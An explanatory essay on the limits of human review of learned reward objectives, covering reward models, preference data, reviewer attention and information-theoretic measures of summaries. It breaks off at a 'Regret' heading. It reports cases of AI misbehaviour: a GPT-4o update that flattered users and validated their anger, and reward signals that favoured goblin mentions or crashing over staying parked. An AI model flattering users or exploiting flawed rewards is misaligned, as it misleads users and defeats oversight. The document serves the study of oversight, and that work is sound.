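# How much of a learned objective can a human reviewer take in?

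## What is a learned objective, and what would it mean to review one?

A learned objective is a scoring rule that a machine-learning system has learned from data, rather than one a person wrote by hand. Developers use such rules to train other systems. In reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, the scoring rule assigns a number to a system's behaviour, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For the language models behind chatbots, the scoring rule is often a large neural network with billions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell what the network rewards by reading them.

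Jenner and Gleave (2022) argue in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that a learned reward may fail to represent what users want, so developers need some way to validate it before deployment. The reviewer, perhaps an engineer or an outside auditor, has a limited attention budget, meaning the time and mental effort available for one review, and therefore works from a description much shorter than the objective. How good the review can be depends on how much of the objective fits into the description and how much of the description the reviewer takes in.

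### Features and weights

The simplest objectives are weighted sums. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for being in a situation s as

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1 that measures one aspect of the situation, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A reward function, like this one, takes in a situation and returns a number for how good it is.

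Their example is highway driving. Suppose the three features have invented weights of −0.7 for a collision, 0.2 for speed and 0.1 for being in the middle lane. A car in the middle lane at nine tenths of its top speed scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. If it hits another car, its score at that moment is 0.28 − 0.7 = −0.42.

Three weights are easy to read, but choosing them is harder. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well, so their algorithm infers the weights from an expert's driving. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, a 2018 driving study, learns the weights from people's choices between two simulated drives. It uses seven features, including speed and the distance to other cars. Both methods produce small learned objectives, in which people picked the features and only the weights came from data.

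### The reward model

A reward model does the same job for text. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score, r(x, y), which is used to train another model. Developers usually build one by modifying an existing language model to output one number instead of the next word. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter language model, by adding a linear predictor on top of its last internal layer.

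A linear predictor is a weighted sum, so the score is still roughly w · φ. But φ is now a long list of numbers that the network computes from the text, and no person chose or named any of them. Most of what a reviewer would want to know is now in the features rather than the weights.

Comparing two scores from a reward model shows which response it ranks higher, but, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RewardExplainer*, it does not show which properties of the responses made the difference. Each score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the habits of whoever supplied the judgments. Most reward models also use a single function for all users although people's preferences differ, and Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) start from this observation in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*.

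Developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and they use rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model applies one by one before a formula combines the results. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats all of these signals as current practice. A rubric is at least partly readable, though much depends on the model that applies it. Reward models trained on preferences cover a wider range of tasks than checkable answers do, but they are the hardest of these for a reviewer because they "can be opaque", as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) puts it.

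### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry formula

Reward models learn to score responses from comparisons. Labellers read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer, and the labelled pairs are the preference data. Some interfaces collect more than a choice between the two. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on training language models, describes an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, used in the early work on Anthropic's Claude. Lambert adds that almost everyone reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected response before training.

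These labels are judgments people make while following instructions under time pressure. Two reasonable labellers may disagree, and a labeller may favour a confident but wrong answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

To get from choices to scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

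P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that a labeller will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training works in the other direction, from the labels to the scores. For each pair, the procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label the labeller chose. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. The procedure then shifts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this across the dataset, without anyone specifying what score a response should get.

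The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the absolute score has no meaning as a probability, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". A reviewer can therefore use the scores to tell which of two responses scores higher, and by how much, but not whether 2 is a good score.

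### Four things to put in front of a reviewer

A reviewer could ask for the preference data, the reward model, samples of the finished system's behavior, or the documents in which the developer set out its intentions. A good account of one can't replace an account of the others, and there is evidence of a gap at each step between them.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every item in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In one pair of models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained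 their own pairs of models under identical settings. The gap was widest early in training and then narrowed, but it never closed with about 77,000 preference pairs. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and another team's models, trained with a modified method, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000.

So a reviewer could read every label in the dataset and still not know which of the two reward models it had produced. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides similar evidence that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were initialized from, whichever preference data they were trained on.

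The next gap is between the reward model and the behaviour of the system that trains against it. This gap can arise even in the simple case, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. The expected total reward of a behaviour is then w · μ, where w is the list of weights and μ lists how much of each feature the behaviour accumulates. If a system's μ is close to the expert's, its total is close to the expert's under any weights of limited size, including the expert's true ones. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can therefore produce near-expert driving with the wrong weights, and it isn't guaranteed to recover the expert's reward function.

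In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found a practical version of the problem in small simulated control tasks. A system that learns alongside a reward may perform well even when the same learned reward fails to train a new system from scratch, so a reviewer who watched only the first system would miss the fault.

Written intentions are the easiest of the four to read and the furthest from the numbers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company's published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages this. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that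 this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Tests of behaviour mostly looked good, and the company launched the update even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Lambert calls the steps from specification to data to behaviour an "unaudited gap", because outsiders cannot check whether a closed model reflects the instructions that its labellers received.

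In a stranger case, the intention, the written instruction, the reward signal and the model's behaviour all differed from one another. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The intention was a playful style, and the published parts of the instruction for that personality do not mention creatures. But in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, yet during training the mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate without the setting. Model-written text full of creatures had also ended up in the data for later training.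 OpenAI did not specify whether the reward came from a network trained on preferences, so the case is a better example of how these four things can differ than of reward models in particular.

The reward model has historically received the least scrutiny of the four. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observed that finished language models were heavily tested inside and outside companies, while the reward models behind them were rarely released or rigorously evaluated. Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 have since improved evaluation, but they mostly measure how often a reward model picks the right response, not why it does.

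### What a review has to decide

A reviewer of a learned objective has to determine whether it rewards what the developer intended and whether it rewards anything else.

Even the first part is easy to get wrong. The three driving weights given earlier, a large penalty for collisions and small bonuses for speed and lane position, look sensible but can reward a car far more for driving and then crashing than for staying parked off the road. The car collects its reward at every step, so if it drives for 99 steps at 0.28 each and crashes on the hundredth, its total is 27.72 − 0.42 = 27.3, while the parked car's total is 0.

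In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison on published reward functions from self-driving research, using a drive that goes well until a crash halfway and a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate the totals for nine of the functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. A network of 72 billion numbers is unlikely to be easier to check by eye than these formulas, which researchers had written by hand and which were short enough to print in full.

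The second part is harder because it has no natural end. A reviewer can test for an intended quality by collecting pairs of responses that differ in it and seeing which one scores higher, but there is no list of unintended rewards to test for. Nobody at OpenAI would have thought to test for gremlins. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found that learned reward functions often worked in surprising ways that depended on accidental details of the environment. Some unintended rewards, such as one for longer answers, are familiar enough to look for. A reviewer will find the rest only if the description they are given happens to include them.

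### Four forms of summary and two kinds of loss

That description can take several forms. Rules state conditions and their consequences, for instance that a response containing an insult loses to one without. Weighted features are named properties, each with a number for how much it adds to or subtracts from the score, as in the driving examples. Examples show particular responses with their scores, or the behaviour that the objective leads to, and the reader has to work out the pattern. Free text describes in ordinary sentences what raises and lowers the score. The explainer that He and colleagues built produces short statements like this for each pair of responses.

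Whatever the form, the summary can leave information out, and the reader can fail to absorb some of what it contains.

A reviewer given all 72 billion numbers of a reward model has the whole objective but absorbs none of it. If the reviewer is told only that the model favours helpful answers, they can absorb all of that, but almost the whole objective is missing. The seven-feature driving reward falls between these extremes. A table of its features and weights is the complete function, but a reader may still misunderstand much of it. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, caution that people may struggle to reason over many features at once, and that even someone who understands every weight may be unable to turn them into a plan of action.

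The two losses are easy to confuse in an experiment. In one test that Sanneman and Shah propose, people see several possible robot behaviours and choose the one that is best by the robot's reward. If a reader chooses correctly 70% of the time, the errors may arise because the summary omitted a feature that mattered or because the reader misjudged one that was there. If a program that applies the same summary mechanically gets 80%, the summary accounts for 20 of the missing points and the reader's mistakes for the other 10.

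The subtraction is not always so clean, because people bring their own expectations. A reader who meets a gap in the summary may fill it by guessing what a sensible objective would do, and may even outscore the program that way. Such success is dangerous in a review, because the reviewer is supposed to find out whether the objective is sensible.

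## How much information can a reviewer take in?

A reviewer needs time to read about a learned objective and enough working memory to think about several parts of it together. Psychologists have measured both limits, but mostly in students, typists and memory champions rather than in people who review reward models, so their figures are only a rough guide to how much a reviewer can take in.

### Reading time

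Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, according to a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants (Brysbaert, 2019, *How many words do we read per minute?*). Most adults read 175 to 300 words per minute. At the average rate, a reviewer could read about 14,000 words in an hour without pausing to think.

One person cannot read all the preference data at that speed. At one minute per comparison, 700,000 pairs, slightly more than the 630,000 mentioned earlier, would take about 11,700 hours, or nearly six working years of 2,000 hours each. One minute is optimistic, since it is just enough to read a 38-word prompt and two 100-word responses and leaves no time to decide which is better. With a 50-word prompt and two 300-word responses, the reading alone would take almost 32,000 hours, or 16 working years.

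At one minute per pair, sixty people could review all the data in about five weeks, but each would see only a sixtieth of it. One reviewer working through a random sample at that rate would see 2,400 pairs in a 40-hour week. If the labels favour some odd habit in one pair in a thousand, the reviewer should expect to see it two or three times, and may well not notice a pattern.

### Ten bits per second

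Words are an awkward unit for comparing a person with a neural network, so some researchers count bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second.

Their first example is a fast typist, who produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Tasks that don't need fast fingers gave similar figures. A champion memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits, at a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Across a dozen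 activities, the estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising random binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The estimate for reading English is 28 to 45.

So 10 bits per second is a rough central estimate, and it depends on the unit researchers count. Speech carries about 39 bits per second when they count sounds and about 13 when they count words, as *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) notes.

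Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, and would be vastly higher if it included them. Sauerbrei accepted the argument for conscious tasks, though, and reviewing is a conscious task.

More important for a reviewer, Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the rate counts only high-level choices, and that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation. The sentence adds few bits, but it brings to mind much that the listener already knows. Jiang leaves open whether people's inner plans run faster than anything they can express.

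### Why the parameter count says little about complexity

A fairly small reward model with 3 billion parameters, or internal numbers, contains 48 billion bits if each parameter takes up 16 bits. At 10 bits per second, someone would need 4.8 billion seconds, or about 150 years without sleep, to read out every parameter. The 72-billion-parameter model described earlier would take about 3,650 years.

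This assumes that all 16 bits of every number carry information and that the reader never slows down. Reading the smaller model would still take about 34 years at 45 bits per second, the top of the range for reading English, and those readers could rely on the regularities of English. It would take 300 years at the rate for random binary digits.

These figures measure storage. The parameter count limits how much a network can hold, but the scoring rule it learns may be much simpler than that limit allows. A network with 3 billion parameters might, after training, score every response by its length, an objective that one sentence would describe completely. Different sets of parameter values can also produce identical scores. If an engineer swaps two units within a layer, along with their connections, every output stays the same.

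Zheng and Meister find a similar gap in the brain. They estimate that the connections between its neurons could store about 50 terabytes, but that a person taking in information at a memory champion's pace, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The second figure depends on their own estimate of the rate, so anyone who thinks people absorb a lot unconsciously will dispute it.

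Counting the labels gives a much lower figure. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so 700,000 labels carry at most 700,000 bits, which a reviewer would need about 19 hours to take in at 10 bits per second. That is an upper limit on what the labels alone added to the reward model. But to interpret those bits, a reviewer would already need to know all the responses and everything the network contained before training on the labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues showed that some of that earlier content survives training on hundreds of thousands of pairs. A particular objective may need a very long description or a short one, and the way to find out is to try shorter descriptions and measure their errors.

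### Working memory and chunks

A reviewer can reread a description instead of memorising it. But weighing one part of an objective against another requires keeping several things in mind at once, and working memory, which people use for this, is small.

The familiar figure of seven items comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). Miller suspected that the many sevens in the psychology of the time were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". In 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that means something to the person. Experimenters get this lower figure when they minimise grouping and help from long-term memory, as *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items stored in working memory* explains.

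The two numbers are compatible. *Simple and Complex Working Memory Tasks Allow Similar Benefits of Information Compression* gives the example of the digits 1984527, which are seven items, but which someone who sees a year at the start can hold as four items (1984, 5, 2 and 7). The limit of four also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* brings together studies in which people recall around eight digits or six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes.

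A good abstraction can convey more than a list because of chunking. A summary might list ten separate findings about a reward model, such as that it rewards praise for weak poems, agreement with a wrong date, and sympathy for unreasonable anger. Few readers could hold all ten in mind while thinking about what they imply. "It rewards flattery" takes up one chunk, and it also leads the reader to expect cases that aren't on the list.

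A reviewer who reads a label such as "flattery" supplies the cases it covers from memory, and those cases may be wrong. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* (Huang and Awh, 2018) proposes that a chunk works as a label, much as "American flag" stands for red, white and blue, and that people retrieve the contents only when they need them. Participants took substantially longer to respond when the material was chunked, and the advantage of chunking disappeared when they had only about a second to respond. If a reward model favours praise for writing but penalises agreement with false claims, a reviewer who takes "flattery" in its usual sense will wrongly conclude that the model favours both.

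Psychologists also disagree about how much room a chunk frees. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes work in which people who were prevented from silently rehearsing recalled about three chunks, whatever the chunk size, which suggests that chunking does free room. But the recognition experiments in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* strongly favoured a different account, in which familiarity helps people rebuild the chunked words but does little for the other words on the list. On that account, a reviewer who recognises "flattery" will remember it better but won't have more room for an unfamiliar finding next to it.

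### Long sessions and workload

Attention also fades during a session. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Reading model responses is more varied than watching a pointer, so the drop may not be the same size, but both involve looking for rare events among many ordinary ones.

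Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person can supply. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare all 15 pairs of these six scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The final average weights each scale by the number of times they picked it. Many studies skip the comparisons and use the unweighted average.

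The score measures how hard the task felt, which may have little to do with how well the person did it. A reviewer who skims may report a low workload and miss half the faults. The performance scale does not solve this, because reviewers cannot count faults they never noticed. If they fill in the form only at the end, the score also does not show when their attention dropped.

### When looking harder does not pay

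A reviewer may also choose to check less carefully. The economist Christopher Sims described this kind of choice in a 2003 model of rational inattention. People in the model can process only a limited number of bits of information, and they use that capacity where it improves their decisions most. If a reviewer has found nothing wrong in the last 200 items, checking the next one closely looks like a poor use of time. The habit can reinforce itself, because a reviewer who checks less carefully finds fewer faults and may conclude that there are fewer to find.

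Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to motivate people to check an AI system rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

The more reliable an AI is, the more an employer must pay to make checking it worthwhile for a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final answer is right, values the effort of a check at $1, and always catches an error when checking. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, skipping the check loses the bonus only one time in ten, so the bonus must exceed $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, the bonus must exceed $1,000, and the employer pays it almost every time. The employer may then rationally give up on human checking, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.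 Oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail, because they can concentrate on those cases.

There is some direct evidence that people respond this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. After observing a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) likewise warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent.

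### What happened when the volume doubled

Giving reviewers more material does not always lead to visibly worse results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

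The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%, which may have helped keep the results steady, although a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI review tools remove the difficulty of reviewing a growing volume of code. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if people have a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

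Counting undone changes also misses many defects and any code that will be hard to maintain later. It would miss even more in a learned objective, where a fault like the reward for goblins can be mistaken for a quirk of style.

Human review of open-source AI research code shows a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter on the code-sharing site GitHub. Pull requests with traces of AI authorship were typically less likely to receive human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished when results were weighted by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

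## How is the loss from simplifying an objective measured?

Shortening the description of a learned objective usually makes the description less accurate. To decide whether a shorter version is worth using, a developer needs to measure how much information the description contains and how wrong its predictions are. Information theory provides both measures, and one research group has tested whether they predict what people understand from a description and how hard they find it to understand.

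### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to compress a signal when only part of it matters in *The information bottleneck method*. In one of their examples, a transcript of speech needs far fewer bits than a recording and keeps every word, but is useless for identifying the speaker. Their method therefore starts by specifying a second quantity that the compressed signal must help predict.

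For a learned objective, X stands for the features of a situation, Y for its reward, and Z for the summary of X, such as which of several groups the situation belongs to. The method looks for the summary that maximises

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

The letter I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one quantity provides about another. I(X;Z) is the complexity of the summary, or how much it retains about the situation. I(Y;Z) is its informativeness, or how much it retains about the reward. The number β is the price of each bit of complexity, so a higher β favours a coarser summary. (Tishby and colleagues attached β to the other term, so in their paper a higher β favours more detail.)

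In the original method, a situation can belong partly to several groups. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (Strouse and Schwab, 2016) introduces a variant that puts each situation in exactly one group, which makes complexity easy to calculate. If a group contains a fraction p of all situations, learning that a situation belongs to it provides log₂(1/p) bits. Complexity is the average number of bits over all situations, so two groups of equal size have a complexity of 1 bit.

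Many researchers prefer to measure errors by distortion rather than lost bits. If someone knows only which group a situation belongs to, their best prediction of its reward is the group's average. Distortion is the mean squared error of these predictions, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones.

### An example with eight situations

Suppose there are eight equally likely situations, with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. A summary can put neighbouring rewards into groups of equal size.

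| Number of groups | Rewards in each group | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7 | 0 bits | 5.25 |
| 2 | 0–3, 4–7 | 1 bit | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 | 2 bits | 0.25 |
| 8 | one each | 3 bits | 0 |

With two groups, the predictions are 1.5 and 5.5. The errors in the lower group are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so its mean squared error is 1.25. The upper group has the same mean squared error.

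The first bit removes 76% of the original error, the second 19%, and the third 5%. If many objectives behaved like this, a reviewer could learn a good deal from a very coarse summary, but the average error can be low even when a rare error is serious.

Distortion depends on how the situations are grouped as well as on the number of groups. Sorting the same situations into even and odd rewards also takes 1 bit and retains 1 bit about the reward, so it matches the earlier summary in complexity and informativeness. But the predictions are now 3 and 4, and the distortion is 5, which is four times that of the earlier summary and hardly better than having no summary.

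The example also shows a problem with the formula, which is that no value of β singles out a summary with two or four groups. Each situation has its own reward, so every bit about the situation is also a bit about the reward, and the formula reduces to (1 − β) times the number of bits. For any β below 1, the best summary keeps all eight situations separate, and at exactly 1 every grouping ties. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that varying β cannot recover the intermediate summaries whenever X fully determines Y. This applies to an ordinary reward model, which always gives the same prompt and response the same score.

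Penalizing distortion instead avoids the problem here. Among the four groupings in the table, the one with two groups is best if a bit counts as much as 1 to 4 points of squared error, and the one with four groups is best if a bit counts as much as 0.25 to 1 point.

Complexity measures how much a reader learns about one situation from being told its group. It doesn't include the effort of learning what the groups are, so it also differs from the length of an explanation. Splitting the eight situations into two random halves has a complexity of 1 bit, the same as splitting them into low and high, but explaining the random split requires a list of situations.

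### Do the numbers predict understanding?

In an earlier comparison, Sanneman and Shah found that hand-made groups of features balanced understanding against workload well. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) generated such groups automatically and tested whether distortion predicts understanding and complexity predicts workload.

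One survey used a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and +1. In the regular grid, one square was worth +1 and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, down to −1. In the random grid, the rewards had no pattern. A second survey used 122 colours. Each colour's reward was either the amount of blue in it or a scrambled version, in which colours with similar amounts of blue could have very different rewards.

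Participants saw a heat map that divided the squares or colours into one to eight regions and gave each region a single value. To vary distortion separately from complexity, the researchers also made regions that were useless for the task. For example, some grid summaries grouped squares into vertical strips, which predicted the reward badly however many there were.

In feature ranking, one of two tests of understanding, participants ranked squares or colours by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons their ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons across both rankings. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, the rankings share two of four distinct comparisons, so the score is 0.5.

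In the best demonstration task, participants chose the path across a grid that they thought would collect the most reward. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. If the best path earns 5, the worst earns −3 and the participant's earns 3, the participant has lost 2 of a possible 8 points and scores 0.75. Participants also answered the six NASA Task Load Index questions about workload.

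Fifty-one people took the grid survey and 47 took the colour survey. The researchers excluded six people from the grid survey and two from the colour survey for failed attention checks or incomplete answers, which left 45 in each. The correlations below are Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

| Task | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
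|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Regular grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, scrambled reward | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

In each survey, every participant did one task of each kind. When the researchers pooled the two tasks and allowed for differences between people, the link between workload and complexity became significant in both surveys. In the colour survey, best demonstration still showed no significant link with distortion.

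The −0.97 correlation mostly reflects how much of the objective the summary contained, and is only weak evidence of how much a person absorbed. The ranking question showed the heat map next to the answer boxes, so participants could copy the order from it. A program that did the same would also have scored worse as distortion rose.

Best demonstration is harder for the reader, who has to turn the values into a plan. On the grids, the heat map covered the same squares as the path, but in the colour task, participants had to find each square's colour on a separate chart, look up its value and then plan a route. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this extra step weakened the link between distortion and performance, and that some people with uninformative summaries found the best path by luck. If the extra step did weaken the link, distortion predicts performance only when the display makes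 the summary easy to use.

These tasks differ greatly from scoring responses with a language reward model. The researchers could list every square or colour, count each one equally and show the whole summary in a single picture. Nobody can list every possible response to every prompt, so a developer has to choose a sample, and both complexity and distortion depend on that choice. The exact method for generating groups also becomes much slower as the number of situations grows, though faster approximations exist. Sanneman and colleagues add that their method needs the true reward. This is less of an obstacle in a review, because the developer can use the reward model to score any response.

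Squared error has a further problem with reward models, because only the differences between their scores matter. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt would not change how the model ranks responses, but it could give a good summary of the model a large squared error.

### Counting correct choices

Reconstruction accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on choices. It is the share of preference pairs for which someone using the description correctly predicts the preferred response, measured on pairs that were not used to write the description. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

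A list of written principles needs an executor, the person, program or model that turns the list into a decision. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave the same principles to two executors. One was a language model that read the whole list, and the other took a majority vote among the principles that applied. Averaged over 18 combinations of datasets and models, the language model was right 65.5% of the time and the majority vote 64.6%, but they agreed on only 78.4% of pairs. Since each pair has only two possible answers, exactly one executor was right on each of the remaining 21.6%. Accuracy therefore depends on both the list and the executor, and two executors with nearly equal scores may be applying different rules.

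An accuracy of 65% is also hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have been. The share of above-chance signal recovered measures how far the accuracy rises from chance toward a ceiling, such as the reward model's own accuracy on the same labels.

share recovered = (description's accuracy − 50%) / (ceiling − 50%)

If the description gets 65% of the labels right and the reward model gets 75%, the description recovers 15 of the 25 points above chance, or 60%. But a description can recover 100% and still be a poor account of the reward model, because the two may be right about different pairs. If each gets 75% of the labels right, they could disagree on as many as half of all pairs. To review the reward model rather than the people who labelled its data, it is better to test the description against the reward model's choices.

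### Changing one thing and scoring again

A description that predicts those choices may still be wrong about what causes them. Suppose every long response in a dataset uses bullet points and no short one does. "It prefers longer responses" and "It prefers bullet points" then have the same reconstruction accuracy. To distinguish them, a developer can remove the bullets, keep the words, and score the response again with the reward model. Success under intervention is the share of such edits for which the description correctly predicts whether the score rises, falls or stays the same.

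This is the most direct of these measures of faithfulness, but it depends on edits that change only one property. Adding an example to a response also makes it longer, so a higher score could come from either change. The measure covers only the properties that someone thought to edit, so it can miss a reward like the one for goblins.

### Distance between reward functions

A count of correct choices ignores the size of the differences. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure that takes size into account, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It compares two reward functions directly, without training a system on either, and ignores changes that cannot affect which behaviour is best.

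One such change is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ can be any score attached to situations, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A system gains a situation's score on entering it and loses that score on leaving. Over a long run, only the contribution of the starting situation remains, which no later action can change.

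EPIC first uses averages to remove any potential-based shaping from both reward functions. It then calculates their correlation ρ over a chosen set of moves and converts ρ into a distance.

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that if the reward depends only on the situation reached, the distance depends only on the ordinary correlation between the rewards. In the eight-situation example, the low/high summary has a correlation of 0.87 with the true rewards and a distance of 0.25. The even/odd summary has a correlation of 0.22 and a distance of 0.63. Multiplying either summary's predictions by ten would greatly increase its squared error but leave its distance unchanged.

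The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such distances as particularly suitable when a dataset includes the true rewards. In a review, the reward model's own scores can serve as the true rewards. A table of weights produces numbers to compare with those scores, but an executor must first turn a paragraph of free text into scores.

The result depends heavily on which moves the comparison includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that matched the true one except near one spot, where it gave a higher reward. Random exploration rarely got past the wall in front of that spot. When measured on random exploration, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, against 0.036 for a good learned reward. But systems trained on Mirage averaged a true score of −30.4, against about −5.5 for those trained on the learned reward. When the researchers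 added moves by an expert, which did get past the wall, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

### Regret

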